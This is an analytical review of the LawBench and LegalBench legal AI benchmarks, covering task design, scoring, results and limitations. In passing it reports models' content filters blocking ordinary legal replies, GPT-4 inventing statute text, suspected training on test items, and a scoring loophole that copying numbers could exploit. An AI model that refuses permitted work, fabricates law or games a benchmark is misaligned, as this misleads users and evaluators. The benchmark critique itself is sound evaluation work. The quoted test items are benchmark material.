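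The first digit gives the level: 1 for memorisation, 2 for understanding and 3 for application.

**Memorisation.** One recitation item asks for the content of Article 257 of the Criminal Law. According to the reference answer, anyone who uses violence to interfere with another person's freedom to marry faces detention or up to two years in prison, and two to seven years if the victim dies. The real article has a third paragraph, under which courts take up the basic offence only if the victim complains. The published answer leaves it out, so a model that recited the whole article would lose points, because ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording matches the reference. The second memorisation task consists of four-option exam questions, such as which country's law decides whether a marriage is valid in a divorce case with a foreign element. (The answer is the law of the place where the couple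 married.)

**Understanding.** A dispute-focus item gives the model both sides of a dispute between a father and his son over a Beijing flat that the father bought and still lives in. The father says his son tricked him into signing a sale contract, had the title transferred and never paid. He asks the court to cancel the contract and return the flat. The son says that he paid in full, that his father signed willingly, and that the other children are manipulating a confused old man. The model has to pick one of sixteen labels, such as "interest", "statute of limitations" and "hit-and-run". The correct label for this item is "contract effectiveness".

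This is closer to a judge's work than a C-Eval question, since the model has to read two conflicting accounts and identify the type of dispute. The judge in this case would still have to decide whether the son deceived his father, whether he paid, and perhaps whether the father understood what he was signing. The label covers all three questions but doesn't identify them. Each item also has exactly one label, so the case of the fallen tile would not fit the format. The parties in that case disagreed about both the company's care and the repair bill, which fall under separate labels, "liability determination" and "loss determination and handling".

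The other understanding tasks are mostly smaller. The model corrects a faulty sentence, sorts a question from the public into one of twenty topics, or lists the victims and stolen goods in a sentence about a theft. For reading comprehension, it answers a question about part of a judgment, such as who the borrowers were in a case about two unpaid loans. In another task, it chooses which of five defence statements conflicts with an accusation. In the published example, a man says that the defendants beat him with a stick because he had detained their cattle. The keyed answer is a statement about an injury with a whip, but another option is a plain denial of guilt, which surely also conflicts with the accusation.

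Four of the eight application tasks each cover one part of the decision in a criminal case, either the articles of law, the charge or the prison term. A fifth, case analysis, again uses questions from the judicial exam. One asks which language the police in Lhasa should use to interrogate a Han Chinese tourist from Guangdong who knows some Tibetan. The answer is Tibetan. The consultation task uses real questions from the Hualv website, and its reference answers include the advice and the article that supports it.

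ChatGPT wrote the items for task 3-2. The developers of LawGPT, an open-source project, gave it provisions of Chinese law and had it invent a scenario and a question for each. The LawBench team selected 5,000 pairs with accurate answers by hand, then narrowed them to 252 core provisions. This method extends the benchmark beyond criminal law with little effort, but a question written from its answer tends to reveal the answer. In the published example, a company's board appoints one of its directors as manager, and the question is which provision lets a board appoint a director as manager. Real clients rarely describe their problems in the statute's words. The expected answer, Article 114 of the Company Law, is also out of date, since a revision that took effect in July 2024 moved the rule to a different article.

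ChatGPT may have had a slight advantage on the task with questions it had written. Without a worked example, it beat the stronger GPT-4 on only two of the twenty tasks, and its lead was larger on this one, at 31.30 to 27.54.

### From prompt to score

The team aimed for 500 items per task, partly to keep testing times manageable. With that many items, an accuracy score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so small differences between models on a single task could be due to chance.

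Each prompt consists of an instruction and a question. The instruction usually prescribes a format, such as writing the answer between a label and an end marker. The team found that models did better with plain language than with legal jargon. It tested every model with no examples (zero-shot) and with one worked example (one-shot), drawn at random from outside the test set. The example slightly improved the scores of most of the stronger models and lowered those of some weaker ones. Wisdom-Interrogatory fell from 10.6% to 0.2% on the opposing-arguments task because it tended to copy the example.

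Prompts were limited to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the program cut off the end of anything longer. By the team's count, this affected only 82 of about 10,000 zero-shot items. But 30 of them belong to task 3-5, which differs from task 3-4 in giving the model the text of the relevant article. That text comes at the end of the prompt, so the program cut off some or all of it on these items, even though the task was meant to measure its effect.

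A rule-based program then extracts the answer from each reply. For prison terms, it looks for numbers followed by "month" or "year" and converts years into months. For article numbers, it splits the reply at the comma that Chinese uses in lists and takes the first number in each piece. If a reply mentioned the year of the offence before the article, the program would take the year as the answer.

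Several of the metrics are versions of F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model gave. In one marital-dispute item, a person sues for a share of a down payment that the couple had not divided when they agreed to divorce. The correct labels are "dividing real estate" and "having joint property". A model that gives only the first has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. F1 is their harmonic mean:

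F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × ½ / 1½ ≈ 0.67

For extracted text, rc-F1 and soft-F1 give partial credit when the words overlap. Proofreading uses F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall, so a model loses more by changing correct text than by missing a mistake. GPT-4 scored only 12.53 on this task because it kept rewriting correct passages.

The scoring rules for replies that include an explanation vary greatly from task to task. In the damages task, the model has to work out how much money a crime involved. The published item describes a man who rode a motorcycle to a village and stole 26 chickens from three owners. An official appraisal in the text values them at 2,094 yuan, which is the correct answer. The scoring program accepts a reply if any number in it matches the correct answer. The team chose this rule because models often write out the whole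 calculation, but it also means that a model could be marked correct for copying out the document.

The opposite happens with multiple-choice questions, where the program searches the reply for every possible option and marks the reply wrong if it finds more than one. A model that answers "A" and then explains why B, C and D are wrong would get no credit, although its answer is more useful to a lawyer than the letter alone.

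LawBench also reports an abstention rate, which is the share of replies in which the scoring program could not find an answer. The name is misleading because the model may not have declined to answer. Some of these replies are refusals prompted by a developer's safety policy, while others are blank or off the subject. On the charge task, many models had high abstention rates because they named charges far from the correct ones, which a lawyer would count as wrong answers. Among the eight models for which the paper gives overall rates, the zero-shot figures ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4 to 7.9% for LexiLaw, a small legal model. The rate excludes the free-text tasks and reading comprehension, since they need no answer extraction.

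### The results of 2024

GPT-4 came first in the 2023 test, but in the published version Qwen-1.5-72B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, overtook it, averaging 56.26 points to GPT-4's 52.35 in the zero-shot test. The gap came partly from memorisation of Chinese law, where GPT-4 scored far lower (35.29 to 52.77), although it scored slightly higher on understanding legal documents (54.41 to 52.97). When asked for an article of a law, GPT-4 sometimes made up the text or answered as if the law didn't exist.

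The six models with special legal training did surprisingly badly. The best of them, Fuzi-Mingcha, averaged 33.05, while Qwen-1.5-7B, a general model of about the same size, averaged 41.41. The team blamed the weak general models underlying the legal ones, and its figures support this. ChatLaw-13B scored 32.76, well above the 17.99 of its base model, Ziya-LLaMA-13B, but well below better general models. Narrow training also seems to have left some legal models unable to follow instructions. Fuzi-Mingcha often answered multiple-choice questions in its own words without choosing an option, and scored 7.8% on the knowledge questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

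Yet Fuzi scored 97.59 on reading comprehension, where the next best model, Qwen-1.5-72B, got 66.47. Fuzi's developers had trained it on similar tasks, and the LawBench team suspected that the training data might have included the test items. The team had no direct proof, and training on other questions from the same competition can also improve a model's score a great deal. Either way, the score is weak evidence of how well Fuzi reads an unfamiliar judgment. It also distorts the overall ranking, because without this task Fuzi's average would fall to 29.65 and it would drop from first to third among the legal models.

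### What newer models score

Developers still use LawBench to test new models. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a report on a Chinese model for legal and government work, gives the broadest recent comparison on all three levels. The table compares some of its figures with those from 2024.

| Model | Results published | Memorisation | Understanding | Application | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 35.29 | 54.41 | 54.05 | 52.35 |
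| Qwen-1.5-72B | 2024 | 52.77 | 52.97 | 61.24 | 56.26 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2026 | 33.47 | 43.66 | 58.52 | 48.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 70.69 | 50.74 | 46.27 | 50.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2026 | 64.32 | 44.76 | 64.05 | 54.43 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 67.47 | 50.33 | 67.07 | 58.74 |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | 45.68 | 56.89 | 65.38 | 59.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2026 | 66.72 | 52.38 | 67.20 | 59.74 |
| PoliLegalLM-30B | 2026 | 68.56 | 54.00 | 67.73 | 60.95 |

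The best score has risen by less than five points in two years, even though models improved greatly at almost everything else. LawBench itself is probably a large part of the reason. In the free-text tasks, even a good answer shares only some of its words with the reference answer, which limits its score. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In the task of sorting public inquiries into twenty topics, GPT-4 scored 44.0% in 2024 and InternLM2-7B, a far weaker model, scored 43.8%. Such a close result suggests that the labels are unclear, and one of them, "Comprehensive Consultation", is vague.

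Some of the new results are hard to explain by differences in legal ability. Qwen3.5-397B is newer and larger than Qwen3-235B but scored 21 points lower on application. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 45.06 on memorisation, while its small version scored 69.19. Perhaps the larger models wrote longer replies that the extraction rules handled badly, but *PoliLegalLM* doesn't investigate this.

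Training a model on similar tasks noticeably raises its LawBench score. The model that PoliLegalLM-30B was built on scored 53.99. Fine-tuning it on legal tasks, including judgment prediction and information extraction, raised this to 60.63. Further training on a large body of legal text and reinforcement learning, which trained the model to favor correct answers over its own poor ones, added only 0.32 points. The same two steps added almost five points on LexEval, which is largely multiple-choice.

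Scores from different papers can't safely be compared. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) gives 63.8 for Qwen-2.5-32B, which would put that older and smaller model ahead of GPT-5. *LRAS* (2026), which describes a method for teaching legal models when to search for information, gives 73.88 for Qwen3-14B without this training, 14 points more than the much larger Qwen3-235B in the table above. The papers must be using different tasks, scoring rules or averages. *LRAS* also takes training questions from JEC-QA and from the 2018 and 2021 CAIL competitions, which together supplied seven of LawBench's twenty tasks. It classes LawBench as "in-distribution", meaning that the test resembles the training data. Its best model's score of 80.10 is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar legal work.

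*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses only three of the benchmark's tasks: predicting law articles, charges and prison terms. The results support the LawBench team's explanation for the weak legal models of 2024, and suggest that legal training can help a great deal if the underlying model is good. DISC-LawLLM-7B, an older legal model, scored 5.4 out of 100 on article prediction, while Qwen3-8B, a recent general model of similar size, scored 79.2. Legal training raised Qwen3-8B's score to 84.8. On charges, it raised the score from 53.7 to 66.6, ahead of every larger model tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

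LawBench's two exam tasks use questions from JEC-QA. *LegalOne* (2026), a report on another family of legal models, tested recent models on the full source. The best, Kimi-K2-thinking, got 65.3%, and GPT-5 got 59.4%. In 2024, Qwen-1.5-72B had scored 76.4% and 70.4% on the two LawBench tasks. The older model probably scored higher because LawBench kept only questions with one correct option, to make the answers easier to extract. On a separate set of legal questions, the model in *Unilaw-R1* got 53.8% of the single-answer questions right but only 23.2% of those with several correct options.

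### What the twenty tasks leave out

No LawBench task asks the model to search a collection of statutes or cases. Fei and colleagues left out case retrieval because the documents were too long for most models of 2023. LAiW, a Chinese benchmark that followed soon afterwards, includes a task on matching similar cases. Document length is now much less of an obstacle. *LegalOne*'s developers trained even their small models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, about sixteen times LawBench's limit.

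The items are also short. The task with the longest inputs, predicting prison terms with the article text provided, averages about 940 Chinese characters per input, perhaps a page and a half. Most of these texts were written by a court or prosecutor who had already sorted the evidence and described what happened. The judge in the tile case would have to sort the evidence first. *InternLM-Law* (2025), a later paper by several members of the LawBench team, reports results on the twenty tasks, a separate test on very long legal texts, and a harder version of the consultation task scored by people.

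The longest texts a model has to write for LawBench are answers to consultations, for which the reference answers average about 400 characters. No task requires a complete judgment, a contract or a statement of claim. In its comparison of legal benchmarks, *PLawBench* marks LawBench as lacking both the drafting of standard legal documents and the confirmation of facts, such as asking a client for a missing date. LawBench also covers civil cases thinly at the application level, where five of the eight tasks concern crime. A model may have to identify the dispute between the father and his son over the flat, but it never has to decide who should win.

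## LegalBench: 162 short tasks built with lawyers

LegalBench covers civil law much more extensively than LawBench does. Most of its tasks concern contracts, lawsuits and other civil matters, but it splits this work into very small questions. In a typical item, the model reads one contract clause and answers one question about it with "Yes" or "No".

### An open call for tasks

Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) started with a prototype of 44 tasks. Thirty-two were about contract clauses. Six tested diversity jurisdiction, the rule that lets a federal court hear a suit between citizens of different states if enough money is at stake. The remaining six covered subjects such as trademarks and hearsay. A task could have as few as 50 to 100 labelled examples, so that a lawyer could write one in a few hours, and the team invited the legal profession to contribute more tasks.

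A version of GPT-3 did best of the five models in the first trials, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on contract clauses and 0.42 on trademarks. The models were worst at explaining how a rule applied to the facts, even when they reached the right outcome. Reasoning step by step improved their results substantially, but it lowered GPT-4's scores on C-Eval's law questions.

By August 2023 the benchmark had grown to 162 tasks from 36 collections of legal data. The LegalBench paper lists 40 contributors, including practising lawyers and law professors. They offered tasks they found "interesting", such as a problem that law students often have to solve, or "useful", such as analysing a contract. The team checked each submission for legal correctness, and the contributors became co-authors. Some wrote new questions, while others provided unreleased data that legal scholars had coded for their own research.

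According to Guha and colleagues, 101 of LegalBench's 162 tasks rework datasets that researchers had already published. The two largest sources are CUAD, a collection of annotated commercial contracts that supplied 38 tasks, and MAUD, a similar collection of merger agreements that supplied 34. Lawyers contributed to these tasks too, because legal experts had labelled both collections, though for a different purpose.

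### Six types of legal reasoning

Guha and colleagues group the tasks into six types by the reasoning they require. Four follow the steps of IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), and the other two cover interpreting documents and understanding legal arguments.

Seventeen tasks test issue-spotting. In sixteen of them, the model reads a post from a legal advice forum on Reddit and says whether it raises a particular area of law. In one item from learned_hands_benefits, someone who lives on support from social services doesn't understand why officials want twelve months of bank information. The model has to say whether the post discusses public benefits, and the correct answer is yes. In the seventeenth task, the model says whether a bill has legal implications for a given company.

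The forum tasks are easier than the name "issue-spotting" suggests, because the question already names the issue. A legal aid lawyer reading the same post would have to identify it unprompted. The posts that don't raise the issue may also be easy to rule out, since it takes little legal skill to tell a dispute over a faulty washing machine from a custody battle. According to LegalBench's *learned_hands_consumer*, half of the posts in the consumer task raise a consumer problem, and the rest are drawn at random from other topics.

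Five tasks test rule-recall, in which the model must know the law without help from the prompt. One of them, rule_qa, has 50 questions. In one, the model must name the four requirements for certifying a class action, a lawsuit that one person brings on behalf of a group, under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The reference answer is "Numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy", which means that the group must be large, its members' claims must raise common questions, and the person suing must have a typical claim and represent the others properly. The other four tasks cover case citations, the citizenship laws of various countries and the ethical duties of judges in New York.

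In rule-conclusion, the prompt supplies the rule and the model works out the result. The prompt for the task ucc_v_common_law gives the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods, meaning movable things such as cars and apples, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. If Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, the answer is the Uniform Commercial Code. Rule-application uses the same twelve tasks as rule-conclusion, but the model also has to explain its answer.

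Interpretation is the largest type, with 118 of the 162 tasks. One item in cuad_audit_right is a clause that gives one party access to an information system at all times, with the right to retrieve, analyse and download everything on it. The model must say whether the clause gives that party a right to audit the other side's books, records or premises to check that it is complying with the contract. The reference answer is yes, though a cautious lawyer might hesitate because the clause does not mention checking compliance.

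The last ten tasks test what the team calls rhetorical understanding. In definition_classification, the model must determine whether a sentence from a court opinion defines a term. One sentence explains the old verb "to animadvert" using the Oxford English Dictionary, so the correct answer is yes. In other tasks, the model must determine why a Supreme Court justice asked a question, or whether a sentence overrules an earlier case.

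These counts add up to 162. Another passage in the paper lists 16 tasks for issue-spotting, 16 for rule-conclusion and 119 for interpretation, which would bring the total to 166. On either count, interpretation makes up more than 70% of the benchmark. CUAD, MAUD and a third contract dataset, ContractNLI, together supply 86 tasks. If every task counts equally, more than half of a model's score depends on how well it reads short passages from contracts and merger agreements.

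### From whole contracts to single clauses

The team had to change older legal datasets, such as CUAD, to make them usable. The original CUAD has about 500 contracts, and its makers valued the work at about $2 million because legal annotation is expensive. They designed it for a program that reads a long contract and marks the passages a reviewing lawyer would want to see, such as a cap on liability or a ban on working for competitors.

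For LegalBench, the team extracted individual clauses and turned each type of clause into a yes-or-no task. The model sees one clause, usually of about 60 words, and decides whether it is of that type. In the prototype, the negative examples were clauses of other types, drawn at random. The format made the test practical for the models of 2022, most of which could read only a few pages at a time, and made marking trivial. But it left out most of a contract reviewer's work. A lawyer checking a supplier's contract has to find the audit clause among dozens of pages, notice if there isn't one, and check whether an exception twenty pages later removes the right to audit.

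Most of LegalBench has the same simple form. There are 112 tasks with two possible answers, 35 with multiple-choice questions and eight in which the model picks from several labels or can give more than one. Nearly all of the multiple-choice tasks come from MAUD. Only seven tasks are open, and in six of them the answer is still something a program can check:

- the name of the case that a passage should cite
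- the term that a sentence defines
- the plaintiff, the companies or the individuals named in a securities complaint (three tasks)
- an amount of tax, which counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true figure

The seventh is rule_qa, which a person has to mark.

Each task has at least 50 items, and the average is 563. The trademark items are about seven words long, while those on corporate lobbying average 878 words. Only the tax calculation task has very long inputs, at about 12,000 words each.

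### Exact match and the price of a mistake

For tasks with fixed answers, the scoring program looks for an exact match with one of the labels, so a model can lose marks for the form of its answer. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, scored 3.9 on issue-spotting, where random guessing would score about 50. It often replied with blank spaces or random characters, so its score is a very poor measure of its ability to recognise a legal issue.

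Because some answers are much more common than others, the benchmark uses balanced accuracy, so a model gains nothing by always giving the common answer. Mistakes on items with the rarer answer also count more. In a task with 90 No items and 10 Yes items, missing a Yes item lowers the score by five points, while missing a No item lowers it by about half a point. That suits a lawyer who is mainly afraid of overlooking a clause, but two lucky guesses on Yes items can also raise the score by ten points.

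The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of metric. Guha and colleagues gave the models written instructions and up to eight worked examples. When they rewrote the technical instructions for five tasks in plain language, GPT-3.5 did better on four of them, by up to 21 points, but much worse on the fifth. The LawBench team had also found that plain language worked better. The choice of examples had a similar effect. For Incite-Instruct-7B, another small model, the best set of four examples beat the worst by more than 20 points on the task about overruled cases. Guha and colleagues therefore treat their published scores as a lower bound, since better prompts might raise them.

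### Marking explanations by hand

No program could mark the explanations for rule-application, so a person with legal training judged each one for correctness and analysis. An explanation failed on correctness if it misstated the rule, the facts or the outcome, or if it contained an error of logic or arithmetic. To pass on analysis, it had to draw the necessary inferences from the facts. An incorrect explanation automatically failed on analysis too.

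In the example of Alice's bike, an answer is incorrect if it says the common law governs the sale on the grounds that it governs all goods. An answer that names the Uniform Commercial Code and only restates the rule is correct, but contains no analysis. To pass on both correctness and analysis, the answer has to mention that a bike is a good.

The method caught errors that a yes-or-no score would have missed. In one item, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. A federal court can't hear the case under the diversity rule, which requires the parties to come from different states and the amount to exceed $75,000. GPT-3.5 got this right and would earn full credit for its conclusion. Its explanation would earn none, because it also said that coming from different states made the parties fail the first condition.

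The marking was strict, perhaps too strict in places. In one hearsay item, Kelly says a witness told her after a crash that Henry had been on his phone while driving. GPT-4 called this hearsay and explained that it was an out-of-court statement offered to prove that Henry was on the phone. The marker gave no credit for analysis because GPT-4 had not explained how using the phone was relevant to whether Henry drove negligently. Many lawyers would have accepted the explanation without that step. The team published an answer guide for each task to make the marking consistent, but the scores still depend on how one person applied it.

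This work took so much time that the team did it only for the three large commercial models, on 30 items from each of the six diversity tasks. LegalBench's *Task organization* provides scoring code for everything except rule_qa and the explanations, which have a marking guide instead. A lawyer therefore has to grade a newer model's explanations to produce comparable scores.

### GPT-4's lead in 2023

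Guha and colleagues tested 20 models. The table gives their results for the three commercial ones.

| Type of reasoning | Tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Rule-recall | 5 | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Rule-application: correctness | same 12 | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| Rule-application: analysis | same 12 | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 |
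| Interpretation | 118 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

GPT-4 was much better at using a rule from the prompt (89.9) than at remembering one (59.2). The recall score is also inflated, because three of the five recall tasks have yes-or-no answers and guessing earns half marks on those. A law firm using the model at the time was therefore better off giving it the text of the law.

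GPT-3.5 scored 78.0 on outcomes, but only 44.2% of its explanations contained adequate analysis. The two figures come from different metrics and partly different items, so the size of the gap means little. Still, a benchmark that graded only outcomes would have overstated GPT-3.5's competence.

The averages also hide large differences within a type. All three models scored at least 88% on the CUAD clauses, whereas GPT-4 got only 47.8% on the multiple-choice questions about merger agreements. Results varied even within the hearsay task. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. GPT-4 was right on 97% of the standard cases and 75% of those involving gestures, such as pointing at someone, but only 45% of those in which a party offers the statement for a purpose other than proving it true. For example, a witness might testify that someone shouted to a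 driver that the bridge was out. If the testimony is offered to show that the driver had a warning, the shout isn't hearsay, because it doesn't matter whether the bridge was out. This distinction makes the rule difficult for students too. The 45% figure is rough, since there were only 20 such items.

### A crowded table in 2026

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, runs LegalBench on new releases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led its *LegalBench Benchmark* in April 2025 with 83.6%. The table of 1 October 2026 covers 149 models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 second at 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon third at 88.30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is sixteenth at 86.02%. Vals AI calls the overall score "largely saturated".

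Models that appear in both tables show how little the remaining gaps mean:

| Model | April 2025 (%) | October 2026 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 79.3 | 82.52 | +3.2 |
| o1 | 77.6 | 80.39 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 83.10 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 84.32 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.9 | 67.32 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73.4 | 70.25 | −3.2 |

Some of these models may have changed without being renamed, and Vals AI may have altered its prompts or scoring. Scores for old models shifted by up to three points, more than the gap between first and sixteenth place. GPT-5.2 scores 82.76% in the newer table, below both GPT-5 and the much older GPT-4.1, which is hard to attribute to legal ability.

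Some of the differences come from the format. Almost all the tasks call for a single word or choice, according to Vals AI's 2025 notes. Claude 2 kept writing a paragraph of explanation however it was told to answer, so Vals AI wrote a special program to extract its answers. Google's content filter blocked many of Gemini's replies to the forum posts, and Vals AI counted those as failures. A blocked reply about a crime is as useless to a court clerk as a wrong one, but it is caused by a safety setting.

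It is also unclear what the overall percentage averages. The leaderboard's description covers all six types of reasoning and shows a marked answer from rule_qa, so Vals AI has kept at least some of the tasks that need a marker. But the description doesn't list the tasks or their weights, or explain who or what marks the free-text answers. The weighting can change the ranking. In the 2023 results, GPT-3.5 leads Claude-1 by 70.6 to 67.1 if every task counts equally, because it was better at interpretation. If the five types with automatic scores count equally, Claude-1 leads by 66.3 to 64.9. Vals AI gives GPT-3.5 64.37%, which suggests that it averages by type, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model.

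The scores for each type are more informative. According to Vals AI, the top scores are about 92% for issue-spotting and conclusions but only 84% for rhetorical understanding. A lawyer who wants a model to sort incoming questions by subject can be somewhat reassured by the first figure, but the second matters more for analyzing the reasoning in a judgment.

### Wrong labels and leaked answers

Errors in the answer key may explain part of the gap between 92% and 100%. If 5% of the labels in a task were wrong, a perfect lawyer would score about 95%. *PoliLegalLM* reports that some items in LawBench's article-recitation task have the wrong article as the reference answer, and that changes in the law have made others out of date. PoliLegalLM's developers removed the clearly wrong items and told the models to answer according to the law of September 2023, so the memorisation scores they published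 in 2026 come from a slightly different test than the 2024 scores.

Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of LegalBench. Guha and colleagues had found no wrong labels when they released it and promised to correct any that came to light, but they warned that scanned documents had left stray or missing characters. Doubtful items aren't hard to find, though. One is the clause about the information system. Another is the rule_qa question that Vals AI prints, which asks where the Federal Rules describe notice requirements. Vals AI marks an answer wrong for naming Rule 5 instead of Rule 4 as the main source, but admits that both rules deal with notice and that the question doesn't specify which kind it means. Some answers in the citizenship task, which has 9,310 questions, will also become wrong as countries amend their laws. Without an audit, a score of 92% could mean that the models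 still make real mistakes or that they are close to the highest score that label errors allow.

Leaked answers would push scores in the other direction. LegalBench took 101 of its tasks from published datasets, and another 29 were already online when the team released the benchmark, so only 32 were new to the web. All the tasks are now public with their answers, whereas C-Eval keeps most of its answers secret. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped create LegalBench, concede that public benchmarks lose value over time because developers may train on published test items, on purpose or by accident.

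They also give an example of a company advertising a score on an easy test. Paxton AI, which sells legal software, announced that its product had scored more than 94% on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to decide whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Guha and colleagues object that simple programs that only count words do almost perfectly on this dataset. LegalBench uses the same kind of data for one of its ten tasks on rhetorical understanding.

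### Short texts and settled answers

Guha and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their benchmark. Apart from the tax calculations, it has no long documents, although contracts and court opinions can run to hundreds of pages. It is entirely in English, and most of it concerns American law, especially federal law and contracts. It also has no task on arguing by analogy from earlier cases, a large omission for a common law country. In the tile case, an American lawyer would look for decisions about falling bricks or loose signs and argue over how similar they were.

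Every question is also supposed to have one correct answer. This excludes disputes in which reasonable lawyers disagree, which are the ones most likely to reach a judge. The trademark task shows how hard it is to exclude them. In this task, models sort product names into five classes, from generic words to invented ones. GPT-4 classified every generic and invented name correctly, but only about 70% of the descriptive names, which describe the product, and suggestive names, which only hint at something about it. The answer key lists "Trim" as descriptive for nail clippers, while Claude-1 called it suggestive. Companies go to court over this distinction because suggestive names get trademark protection much more easily.

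Finally, each task tests one step of IRAC by itself. A model that recognises a benefits problem in a forum post doesn't have to find the rule on benefits, apply it to the writer's bank records and tell the writer what to do. In real work, a mistake in an early step usually makes the later steps wrong too. If a model got each of the four steps right 92% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right in about 72% of cases.

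## How the two designs differ, and what later benchmarks changed

LawBench and LegalBench both break legal work into small tasks, but they choose different ones. An invented dispute illustrates the difference. In March 2023 Chen lends Wei, a former colleague, 200,000 yuan to open a noodle shop in China. Wei promises to repay it within a year, and his sister signs the loan note as guarantor. Wei repays 30,000 yuan and then stops, and in November 2024 Chen sues them both. Wei says he received only 180,000 yuan because Chen deducted the interest in advance. His sister says Chen should get the money from Wei first.

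### One loan, three test items

A C-Eval question would probably test a single rule from this dispute. It might ask how a guarantor is liable if the contract doesn't specify the type of guarantee. The options would include a general guarantee, under which the creditor normally has to pursue the borrower first, and joint liability, under which the creditor can go straight to the guarantor. Article 686 of China's Civil Code makes it a general guarantee, and a candidate who remembers that can answer without any facts about Chen or Wei.

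A LawBench item would more likely start from a court's account of the facts. *LawBench* prints a similar one, a reading comprehension item in which a woman and her partner borrow 50,000 and then 150,000 yuan, and her daughter guarantees the larger loan. The question is who borrowed the money, and the answer is the couple's two names. Each signed one note as borrower and the other note as the borrower's spouse, although the court found that they had never registered a marriage. The judge may therefore have had to decide whether each also owed the other's loan, while the model only has to find the names. In Chen's case, the question in this task might be who guaranteed the debt.

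A LegalBench version of the loan example would have to be set in America, and it would probably include one clause of the contract. If the clause said that the guarantor owes no more than $20,000, the question would be whether the clause caps her liability, and the correct answer would be yes.

A model could get all three items right and still misjudge whether Wei's sister is liable. The note sets no time limit for the guarantee, so Chinese law gives Chen six months from the due date to sue Wei. The loan fell due in March 2024 and Chen sued in November, so the sister no longer owes him anything. The judge has to check this even if the sister never raises it. The judge also needs the bank records, because a lender may not deduct interest in advance. If Wei is telling the truth, his principal would be only 180,000 yuan. The judge must then decide whether the 30,000 yuan counts toward interest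 or principal, and write the judgment.

### Legal work and court work

The items differ so much because the two legal benchmarks started from different materials and different ideas of what a legal skill is.

| | LawBench | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Legal system | Chinese national law | Mostly American law |
| Organising theory | Three levels of Bloom's taxonomy | IRAC, plus interpretation and rhetorical understanding |
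| Who made the tasks | Computer scientists, with some advice from students with a legal background | 40 contributors, including lawyers and law professors |
| Typical text | Facts and arguments from court records | Contract clauses and company documents |
| Answer format | Labels, numbers, extracted passages and free text | Mostly yes or no, or one option |
| Metrics | Accuracy, versions of F1, ROUGE-L and nLog-distance | Mostly balanced accuracy; a person marks explanations |
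| Length of the text | At most about 940 Chinese characters on average in any task | Usually from a few words to several hundred; about 12,000 words in one tax task |
| Weighting | All 20 tasks count equally | A separate average for each type of reasoning |

The two benchmarks cover rather different legal work. According to the descriptions in *LawBench*, at least eleven of its twenty tasks take their text from judgments or other case records. In LegalBench, only eleven of 162 tasks use court opinions. One, for example, asks whether an excerpt from a Canadian tax decision says who won. Most of the other tasks use contracts, but some use privacy policies, insurance policies or companies' statements about their supply chains.

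A company's lawyer may read such documents all week, whereas a judge interprets them mainly when the parties disagree. A court that wants help with case files and judgments can therefore learn little from an overall LegalBench score, though this is not a flaw in the benchmark.

### Are the foreign benchmarks all common law?

*LawBench* attributes the difference to legal family, but of the five foreign benchmarks it assigns to the common law, only LegalBench fits reasonably well. The Korean LBOX OPEN and the Swiss SCALE do not belong there. LEXTREME has texts in 24 languages, most of them spoken mainly in continental Europe, and LexGLUE combines American law with that of the European Union, most of whose members have civil law systems. The first version of *LawBench*, from September 2023, made the safer point that legal systems vary and that a Chinese one needs its own tasks.

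The published version also says that benchmarks for civil law countries should emphasise connecting articles to facts and working out the result, while those for common law countries should emphasise recognising similar cases and understanding why judges decided them as they did. By this standard, LBOX OPEN looks rather like LawBench, since it includes judgment prediction. LegalBench falls short as a common law benchmark because it has no task on arguing by analogy.

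### What an average hides

LawBench's overall score is the plain mean of twenty task scores, although the metrics behind them have very different ranges. Eight models in *LawBench* average about 18 on legal consultation, which is scored with ROUGE-L, and about 80 on predicting prison terms without the article text, which is scored by how close the prediction is. Because the metrics differ, these averages do not show that the models are four times better at sentencing than at giving advice.

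The ranking depends on how far apart the models score on each task, rather than on these levels. If every model scored 80 on a task, the task would add four points to every total without changing the ranking. The gaps between models vary greatly from task to task. The table shows the range of scores for the same eight models, tested without worked examples. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst models on each task, in points of the overall score.

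| Task | Metric | Lowest | Highest | Overall points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison term, without article text | nLog-distance | 76.06 | 82.62 | 0.3 |
| Consultation | ROUGE-L | 13.39 | 24.30 | 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension | rc-F1 | 33.45 | 97.59 | 3.2 |
| Knowledge questions | Accuracy | 7.80 | 76.40 | 3.4 |

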